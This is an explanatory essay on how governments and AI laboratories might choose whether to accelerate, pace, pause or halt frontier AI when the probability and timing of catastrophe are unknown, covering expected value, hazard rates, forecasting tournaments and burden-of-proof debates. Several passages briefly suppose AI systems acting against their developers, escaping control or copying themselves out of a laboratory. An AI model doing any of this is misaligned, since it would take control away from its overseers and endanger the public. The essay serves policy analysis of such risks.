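# AI Policy When the Probability and Timing of Catastrophe Are Unknown

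## The decision and the kinds of uncertainty in it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some of the developers who build these systems and the scientists who study them think a coming generation could cause a catastrophe. Others think the danger is remote. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on a vast scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. *Existential risk* is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Before anyone can show which side is right, governments and AI laboratories have to choose how fast the technology advances, and leaving things as they are is also a choice.

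A government can speed up AI development by subsidising chips, data centres and power plants, or it can leave the companies alone. It can pace them, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without ending it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing more exactly as controlling when AIs above a set level of capability appear in one country or in the world. A government can also order a pause, with the intention of restarting later. An open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months. A proposal described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* would last about ten years, because factories would switch to chips that run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The most restrictive option is a halt with no restart date. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed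 a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

A laboratory has the same range of options for its own models, but its rivals need not follow. Some of the options are so far only proposals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

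In December 2026 the choice is an open political question. President Trump and several of his allies want American development to keep accelerating, WPXI reports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the SAFE AI Act, under which a federal body could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". California's legislature returns on 7 December to recommendations from the governor. Wiblin, who supports them, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that they would let the state cap the computing power a company gives to AIs doing AI research.

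Whoever decides can make two kinds of error. The first is to restrain a technology that would have been safe, which loses the benefits it would have delivered in the meantime and perhaps a lead over a rival. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, expects large gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he counts them among his reasons against stopping. The second error is to release something catastrophic. A government can lift an unnecessary pause, although some patients may have died waiting for a treatment and a rival may have pulled ahead. Nobody can recall a system that has escaped human control or change a policy after human extinction.

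With the evidence fixed, reducing the chance of approving a dangerous system raises the chance of blocking a safe one, and vice versa. A regulator who demands proof of safety will block many safe systems, but one who demands proof of danger instead will eventually let a dangerous system through. Either decision is also hard to judge afterwards. After a halt, nobody finds out whether the system was safe. If a government approves a system with a 10 percent chance of causing disaster, nine times out of ten the result looks the same as if the system had been harmless.

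### Four unknowns

Two people who disagree about how fast AI should be developed may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, when AI becomes capable of causing one, how much a given policy changes the likelihood, or how large the losses and benefits are. They can agree on one of these questions and still disagree on the others.

The likelihood of catastrophe gets most of the attention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of managing the risks of frontier AI and notes a lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the speed of technological change.

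Timing matters even among people who agree on how likely catastrophe is. A *timeline* is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when a given level of AI capability will arrive. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act would make emergency halting orders available almost at once, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The delayed measures could do a great deal against a dangerous system that arrives in five years, but nothing against one that arrives in twelve months.

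People overlook how much a policy changes more often than they overlook the other unknowns. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. That seems right, but it leaves the difficult question of what each measure achieves. For example, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei announced that the main training run of his company Anthropic's next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, and called the delay "very substantial". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put a delay of that kind through a forecasting model and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects the model understates the effect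 a little. These judgements are compatible because Amodei compares six weeks with the few months that separate American companies, while Lifland estimates how much later a dangerous capability would arrive, given that research continues during the delay.

A policy that delays catastrophe does not necessarily make it less likely. That depends on what people do with the extra time and on how others respond. If a country slows down and a less careful rival takes the lead, the policy could make catastrophe more likely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues against this common fear. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work closely, so an American slowdown would slow them as well. The estimate may be wrong, but whether an American slowdown raises or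 lowers the probability of catastrophe depends on how much it would slow Chinese laboratories.

The size of the stakes is uncertain in a different way, because it depends on values as well as facts. One factual question is how many lives AI-driven medicine would save in a decade. The questions of value are how much worse it is for humanity to end than for most of humanity to die, and how much weight to give people not yet born.

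### What p(doom) leaves out

*P(doom)* is the popular shorthand for a person's probability that AI ends in existential catastrophe. Amodei's estimate, repeated by WPXI, of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" is typical. Such a number is not enough to choose a policy, because it comes with no date, no definition of "badly" and, most importantly, no stated assumption about what governments do in the meantime.

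What a decision needs is a difference. Write p₀ for the probability of catastrophe without some measure, p₁ for the probability with it, L for the loss if catastrophe comes, and C for the cost of the measure, delayed benefits included. *Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By that standard the measure is worth

(p₀ − p₁) × L − C.

The value of a restriction depends on how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe, so adding twenty percentage points to the probabilities with and without it would not change the result. Someone with a higher p(doom) may therefore have reason to oppose a restriction that someone with a lower p(doom) should support. Suppose catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units and the restriction a loss of 10. A pessimist thinks the restriction would lower the probability of catastrophe from 50 percent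 to 49.9 percent. It is then worth 0.001 × 1,000 − 10, or −9, and the pessimist should vote against it. An optimist who thinks it would lower the probability from 5 percent to 1 percent gets 0.04 × 1,000 − 10, or 30, and should vote for it.

Low estimates can also mislead. Someone may put p(doom) at 5 percent because they expect governments to intervene in time. If a minister then cites the 5 percent as a reason not to intervene, the estimate no longer applies, because it depended on governments intervening.

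Estimates of how much a policy would change the risk of catastrophe are useful but rare. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives figures for a modelled laboratory: a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, against 8 percent under a policy that puts all computing power into safety research before resuming development. That policy forgoes 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The 75 percent is a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, and the 8 percent rests on an assumption about how productive safety research is. The 67-point difference is therefore an illustration, not a measurement, of the policy's effect on risk. Gan reports risk and lost services separately, so readers who want to judge the policy must decide for themselves how much loss of services a given reduction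 in risk would justify.

### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns

The formula assumes that someone knows p₀ and p₁, but whether anyone does depends on the kind of uncertainty. In the safety standards that Ziosi and colleagues follow, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The economist Frank Knight defined risk more narrowly in 1921. As Nordström (2021) summarises his distinction in *AI under great uncertainty*, a decision is under risk when the decision-maker knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and under uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or do not exist. *Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty for which there is no agreed basis for assigning probabilities.

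Daniel Ellsberg published the standard illustration in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls. The known urn has 50 red and 50 black, and the unknown urn has red and black in a proportion you aren't told. You name a colour, choose an urn and draw a ball, and you win $100 if the ball matches. Drawing from the known urn is a case of risk, with an expected value of 0.5 × $100, or $50. Drawing from the unknown urn is a case of Knightian uncertainty, although you can still have a *credence* about it, a degree of belief stated as a probability. You might settle on 50 percent for red because you have no reason to favour either colour, and then the unknown urn also has an expected value of $50.

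Many people nevertheless prefer the known urn, whichever colour they are to bet on. No single credence can explain this. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies a credence below 50 percent that the unknown urn yields red, and preferring it for a bet on black implies the same about black. But the ball is one or the other, so the two credences have to add up to 100 percent. Either these people are making a mistake, or it can be reasonable to treat a 50 percent credence that has a basis differently from one that has none. Much of the theory of deciding without good probabilities developed from the disagreement over which is true.

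A researcher who says "10 percent" about AI catastrophe is reporting a credence, not a known chance like that of a draw from the known urn. In some respects the AI case is worse than the unknown urn, where you at least know that there are two colours, what each pays, and that your choice doesn't change the contents. It is more like an urn with an unknown number of colours, where the players disagree about what each colour is worth and the balls change as you reach in. *Deep uncertainty* describes situations like this, in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes.

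Nordström argues that AI policy belongs in this class. Her subject is narrow AI in public services, but frontier systems seem unlikely to be easier. She borrows a classification from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that helps to sort the four unknowns. Factual uncertainty is about the state of the world, and more research may reduce it. Possibilistic uncertainty is about what could happen at all, and it is harder to reduce because no one can test for an outcome that no one has thought of. Interactional uncertainty is about what other agents will do, such as how China would respond to an American slowdown. Value uncertainty is about one's own values, and more information about the world will not necessarily reduce it. Waiting to know more is therefore a sensible response to some of the unknowns but does not address others.

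### Hazard rates

A probability of catastrophe means little without a period of time. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H).

At 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Adding the monthly figures would give 12 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts the later months at full weight even in cases where catastrophe has already struck. The gap widens with time. Five years at the same rate give H = 0.6 and a probability of 45 percent, and ten years give H = 1.2 and a probability of 70 percent. Hazards also add up across actors. If four companies each create a separate hazard of 1 percent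 a month, H after one year is 0.48 and the probability is 38 percent.

The formula can also be used to find H from a probability, and a probability of 75 percent gives H = ln 4, about 1.386. Gan spreads that over a full-speed takeoff of 18 months, which makes the average hazard 7.7 percent a month.

If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays constant, however small it is, the probability that catastrophe eventually happens approaches 100 percent. So anyone who puts the long-run probability well below 100 percent must expect the yearly risk to fall at some point, and it is fair to ask them what will make it fall.

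### State risk and step risk

The effect of slowing down on the total risk is not obvious, because that risk has two parts. *State risk* builds up with time spent in a condition. A deployed model that might act against its developers' intentions has more chances to do so the longer it runs. *Step risk* comes with each advance, however fast it is made, because training a stronger model creates something whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and compares the two risks to the dangers of a climb, where each day spent high up carries a risk and so does each stretch of rock.

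Suppose state risk is 0.5 percent a month, and the whole advance from today's systems to much stronger ones carries a step hazard of 0.10. If the advance takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, a probability of 17 percent. At half the speed, it takes 36 months and the cumulative hazard is 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28, a probability of 24 percent. Step risk is unchanged because the laboratories take the same steps, but the accumulated state risk doubles because they take twice as long. A complete pause stops step risk while it lasts, but the systems already in use keep adding state risk.

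This count runs to a fixed level of capability, and counting to a fixed date gives a different result. By the end of month 36, the fast world has had the stronger systems for 18 months, and if the state risk is still 0.5 percent a month, its total is also 0.28. If stronger systems are more dangerous to operate, as Gan assumes, the fast world has by then run the greater risk. Counting to a fixed capability is right if the danger ends when the stronger systems arrive, for example because they help make everything after them safe, but if the danger continues, the count should run to a fixed date.

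If risk is added up until AI reaches a fixed capability, slowing down lowers the total only if something useful happens in the added months. In the example, safety research would have to cut both hazards by about a third to offset the extra state risk. If it halved them, the slow path would have a total hazard of 0.14 and a 13 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 17 percent on the fast path. The case for delay therefore depends largely on how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan notes that nobody has measured this in units of hazard.

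## Whether AI catastrophe can be given a probability

The calculations so far took probabilities as given, such as Gan's 75 percent for a laboratory at full speed. If those figures have no basis, nobody can use them to work out what a restriction is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, make that case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to academics making them or companies using them. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to try to convince a sceptic, which are pointing to similar past cases, deducing the figure from a theory, and asking for trust in personal judgement, and that all three fail for human extinction by AI.

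### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates the probability of a new one. No reference class is uniquely correct, but for car accidents this hardly matters, since a different set of records might change the estimate by only 20 percent. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. No country had ever left the eurozone when people were forecasting a Greek exit in 2015. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that one could still treat an exit as another failed negotiation, or as another withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor respond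 that none of these bears on the two things in doubt, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate the energy of an impact to how often impacts of that size occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impacts above 1 unit of energy happen ten times a year, those above 10 units once a year and those above 100 units once a decade. Each tenfold increase in energy then makes impacts ten times rarer. Scientists can also use nuclear weapons tests and physics to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and end agriculture worldwide. If that takes 10 million units, the trend implies one such impact every million years on average,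 or a chance of 1 in 10,000 per century.

Nobody has a comparable law for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as many computations as a human brain performs, but this assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on loss of control. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out another difference. An astronomer can estimate the probability of an impact without human action, then estimate how much a deflection mission would lower it. Without human action, there would be no AI and no risk from it. The baseline could instead be developers who increase capability and do nothing about safety, but real companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. The probability without a given measure, p₀, is therefore hard even to define, let alone estimate.

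*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list the harms frontier AI might cause, and that a probability distribution needs such a list because the probabilities of everything that could happen have to add up to 100 percent. By contrast, doctors know what liver damage looks like, so a drug regulator mainly needs to find out how often a new drug causes it.

The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe such figures as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster who cannot point to past cases or a theory has no more to go on than anyone else, and can only ask to be trusted because of a good record on other questions. They add a political premise, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that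 forbids a company to publish a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) has to explain the sacrifice to those who would have used the model, and a guess of 10 percent from a forecaster with a good record is a poor explanation.

### What forecasters and surveys report

Much of the evidence on how far such judgements differ comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Because nobody can settle a bet on human extinction, the institute paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

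The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Estimates varied even more within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, while another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less, and the lowest quarter gave figures too close to zero to read on the published chart.

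Differences of this size can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 units and the restriction meant a loss of 10. If the restriction halved the risk, its net value would be 5 units at the experts' median (0.015 × 1,000 − 10) and −8.1 units at the superforecasters' median (0.0019 × 1,000 − 10).

Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm their existing views on questions where no result would soon embarrass them. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.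 According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Their AI figures therefore seem to reflect a general outlook on the world more than knowledge of AI.

However, the tournament is imperfect evidence that nothing could have changed their minds. In comments under the announcement, several participants blamed the format, in which they exchanged written notes with mostly anonymous teammates, sometimes a week apart. Other commenters doubted that the experts were typical. They noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and that 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common.

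The wording of a question can also greatly affect the estimates people give. In a companion survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. One commenter suspected that the sample probabilities printed beside the question had more effect than the format. An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters.

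The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 short-range questions that had resolved, and it reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to what then happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The experts had given that 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Anyone whose low estimate of the danger rested on an expectation of slow progress should therefore have raised it. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. The institute also found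 no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so the results so far give little help in choosing between the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

Surveys reach more people but require less thought from each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In response to one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean suits someone who needs a single probability for a decision and thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right.

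Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss this survey, partly because the people who reply to it may be more worried than those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the researcher who leads the survey, says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Selection may also happen earlier, since believing that AI will change the world is a reason to become an AI researcher. However, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or whether people who find the arguments unconvincing don't go on to study them.

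More recent estimates still vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review, lists published estimates by well-known people that range from below 0.01 percent, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these estimates refer to extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) records that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 of the 5 percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began, which mostly reflects who chooses to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at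 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the researchers' question. Their 10 percent is probably more a summary of what people have written than new evidence, because the models learned from human writing.

Forecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a survey from May and June 2026 on the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. A minister could reasonably plan for such an event based on these figures, but they do not measure how likely one is to lead to human extinction.

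### Whether a track record could help

Weather forecasters earn trust by being right often. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could earn it this way for rare catastrophes, because a track record would not expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probabilities of the events they forecast, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports each probability exactly. G does too, except that G reports 1 percent for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing F ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between forecast and outcome, it would take around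 a trillion. They conclude that the exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

The numbers are that large because F and G answer *different* questions. F's questions may happen to be harder than G's, and this luck affects their scores far more than F's tiny advantage does. (The hundred million leaves out constant factors, which raise it to about two billion.) Forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, and then the luck mostly cancels out, because F and G give the same answer and get the same score on 99 questions in 100.

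The remaining questions have a true probability p below G's floor, which we can call ε, here 0.01. If the event happens, F scores ln p and G scores ln ε, so F falls behind by ln(ε/p). If it doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p. The first outcome has probability p, so F's expected gain on the question is approximately

p × ln(p/ε) + (ε − p).

Averaged over all values of p from 0 to ε, this is ε/4, or 0.0025 per question. The variance comes almost entirely from the rare cases where the event happens. It is roughly the average of p × (ln(p/ε))², which is also ε/4. After n such questions, F's expected lead is nε/4 with a standard deviation of √(nε/4). For F to be ahead with 95 percent probability, the expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations, so

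√(nε/4) = 1.645, and n = 4 × 1.645² / 0.01 ≈ 1,080.

Only one question in a hundred is of this kind, so the tournament needs about 108,000 questions in all. This figure assumes that F's lead is normally distributed, but a few unlucky events can shrink its lead a lot. Allowing for that raises the requirement to about 1,400 questions of this kind and 140,000 in all. The same calculation for the Brier score gives roughly 800 and 80,000, far fewer than a trillion.

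A larger exaggeration is easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine a forecaster who gives 1 percent to events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1 percent were correct, the chance that none of 300 independent events happened would be only about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So if none of 300 well-chosen events happened, that would be good evidence that the forecaster's estimates were too high.

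This weakens the claim that no record could expose exaggeration, but it doesn't give anyone a record on AI extinction. The whole 2022 tournament had only 172 questions. Even a forecaster who had passed a test with thousands of rare events, such as floods, epidemics and bank failures, would still have to show that the skill carries over to AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a forecaster who predicts elections brilliantly but shouldn't be believed when announcing, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The rest of the scoring argument therefore mostly repeats the reference-class problem.

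Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range in mind has a reason to report something near the top of it. But if a forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent, the report with the best expected score is the mean, 0.505 percent, which is about fifty times the lower figure and half the higher one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that the rule rewards reporting the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a belief. Calculating an expected loss also requires the mean, however, so for a policy decision the scoring rule is a weak reason to call the estimates inflated.

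Defenders of forecasting reply, more practically, that the final probability is the least useful part of the exercise. A regulator can ask a forecaster who says 10 percent and one who says 0.1 percent what they expect to happen before any catastrophe. Perhaps the first gives a 60 percent chance that an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory within three years, and the second gives 2 percent. The regulator then knows which warning sign to watch for, and after three years one of the forecasters will have lost some credibility. Words like "negligible" cannot be checked this way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument, since they favour forecasting AI milestones and economic effects.

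The reply works only if the two camps make different near-term predictions, and in the 2022 tournament they mostly did not. The report on the tournament, as quoted by a commenter under the institute's announcement, found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between those most and least concerned about AI. If both sides make the same predictions for the next five years, the results cannot show which side is right about the following seventy.

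### Building the figure from parts

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues that history offers some guide to the probability of human extinction by AI. The event has no precedent, but he thinks its three components do: someone has to build AI more capable than humans, it has to act against human interests, and humanity has to lose the resulting conflict. Precedents for the first include chess and Go, where machines already outperform people. Precedents for the second include a system that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it all because that was quickest. For the third, invasive species have wiped out native ones, and humans have raised the extinction rate to 100 to 1,000 times its historical level. Multiplying the probabilities of the three components gives the probability of extinction by AI.

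The arithmetic is sound as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but the product of uncertain numbers is still uncertain. If the precedents put each of the three steps between 20 and 80 percent, the product lies between 0.8 percent (0.2³) and 51 percent (0.8³). Tokson gives no figures for the steps, and deriving one from a precedent requires an argument that the precedent is similar enough to the step. The data-deleting system was weak and its failure was obvious, whereas the step in question concerns a very capable system that developers have tested after years of learning from such failures. Invasive species were not designed by the species they displaced. The product also covers only one route to extinction. The probability of other routes, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a disease, has to be added.

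Still, breaking the estimate into steps helps people find disagreements that evidence can address. Two people who differ about the total may find that they agree about the first step and differ only about the second, which safety researchers can study. This is useful even if it doesn't produce a number that a government could quote.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a permanent institution that would do something similar. American insurers already estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. For 2024, the government's terrorism insurance programme asked them to do this for a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. For AI, one team would repeatedly write detailed scenarios of this kind, and a separate team of underwriters would assign probabilities and losses to them. Each round would add some disasters that nobody had imagined before. Separating the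 teams matters because an author who has spent weeks on a vivid scenario is likely to find it too plausible. But the underwriters would have no claims history for an AI takeover, and they could not price disasters that no team had thought of.

Tokson's second argument does not require a numerical probability. Governments already act on risks they can only estimate roughly, in climate policy, pandemic planning and genetic modification, and many scholars of regulation think precaution is justified when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. (He relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.) He admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater than in those fields. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, it also differs in kind, because climate scientists at least know which quantities to measure. The precedents show that a government may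 act without a precise probability, but not which action to take or how much to give up for it.

Tokson's appeal to expert opinion also needs correction. He writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more. But when Grace and colleagues put one such question to 1,321 researchers, the median answer was 5 percent, so at least half of them answered 5 percent or less. The survey also included several differently worded questions about extinction, and Tokson's claim could only come from one of those or from another survey.

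### Going ahead without a figure

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can defend any figure, the economist Tyler Cowen thinks we should go ahead with AI. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) points out that when people began using the printing press and fossil fuels, nobody had much idea what they would lead to. The press helped bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet he argues that anyone replaying history would still accept it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also distrusts how people become alarmed. He argues that they get gloomier the longer they speculate, because destruction is easy to describe and a future that goes well is too complex to picture.

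So far, this argument does not favour any particular policy. Cowen's case for AI comes later in the post, when the critic asks whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. A society that refuses AI would therefore face radical uncertainty too, but without AI's benefits. Those benefits include help against other existential risks and a longer American lead over China, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. Cowen does not claim that AI is safe, and he supports work to make it safer and has funded some. He argues that we can't predict the outcome of either choice, so we should decide based on what we do know, which he thinks favours AI.

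The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023), accusing Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He asks the reader to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, and argues that having no idea what it would do would not reassure us.

Alexander then looks for a better argument in Cowen's post and considers two that Cowen might have meant. The first is that major inventions have never killed everyone, so the base rate is near zero. Alexander could reply that among our ancestors, more intelligent species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, so the base rate is near 100 percent. He calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and neither side can win it without arguing for one class over the other. The second argument is that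 extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 percent chance. But anyone can lengthen the list by inventing harmless outcomes, and the outcomes may not be equally likely. Alexander's own estimate is 33 percent, which he reaches by thinking the question through rather than by counting.

This is a good answer to half of Cowen's post. Agnosticism does not make extinction "distant", and the record of past technologies is less reassuring than it looks, since an invention that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. But when Alexander quotes the post, he omits the passages on the end of stasis and on China, which connect the passage on distant possibilities to "So we should take the plunge". He doesn't answer the claim that refusing AI also has unpredictable consequences.

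Even if that claim is right and things will change whatever we do, it doesn't follow that every course is equally dangerous. A country can change at different speeds, and pacing is one of the options. Cowen's reasons for not waiting are predictions about the medium term, which he says nobody can foresee. He expects that a slowdown would give China the lead and that no agreement is possible. The first prediction also conflicts with ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese laboratories would slow down too.

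Alexander goes too far in the other direction when he writes that if you know nothing at all about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50 percent. This is harmless for a nonsense sentence considered alone. For AI, the probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, and a person who knows nothing has no reason to prefer one division over another. Extinction gets 50 percent if the outcomes are "AI wipes out humanity" and "AI does not", but a third if the outcomes are that AI wipes out humanity, leaves it worse off or leaves it better off.

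The rule also leads to contradictions. If AI, nuclear war and an engineered disease are each given a 50 percent chance of being what finally ends humanity, the probabilities add up to 150 percent, even though only one of them can be. Giving 50 percent both to extinction by AI before 2050 and to extinction by AI before 2100 implies that there is no risk of it between 2050 and 2100, because the second period includes the first. Alexander's objection to counting scenarios, that nothing makes them equally likely, applies just as well when there are only two.

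A weaker version of his point still holds. Anyone who says 1 percent, "distant possibility" or 50 percent needs to give an argument, because ignorance alone does not justify any of these estimates.

### The burden of proof

When neither side can prove its case, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a forum post about why people talk past each other on AI risk, describes how this affects the probabilities people report. Someone might think that there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a 50 percent chance of no catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance that their way of thinking about the question is wrong. People rarely report all three numbers. They add the third to one of the others, usually counting it against the side they think has the burden of proof. Two people with these same beliefs could then disagree about the risk, with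 one saying 20 percent because the worriers must prove danger and the other saying 50 percent because the developers must prove safety.

In the interview he announced as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) puts the burden of proof on people who worry about AI risk. He argues that they need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar reason for examining only how forecasters might overestimate the risk. They say that high estimates are the ones that need defending because people are using them to justify restrictions, and that they would examine possible underestimates as closely if anyone used low estimates to justify restrictions.

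Tokson objects that if a government could never act on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, it would have to repeal a huge number of its laws. Alexander objects to assuming something is safe until someone proves otherwise. He recalls that early in 2020, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had done the study yet, but the lack of evidence became a reason against quarantine.

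Concern for freedom can also support restricting AI. A ban on open models restricts people who have done no harm, so it is reasonable to ask for a strong case before imposing one. But a laboratory that trains a system which might escape its control exposes people who never agreed to the risk. We don't usually require the neighbours of a chemical plant to prove that it will explode before we regulate it. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects people who want to build or use AI from restrictions based on controversial beliefs about danger, but it doesn't protect others from risks taken on the controversial belief that the danger is small.

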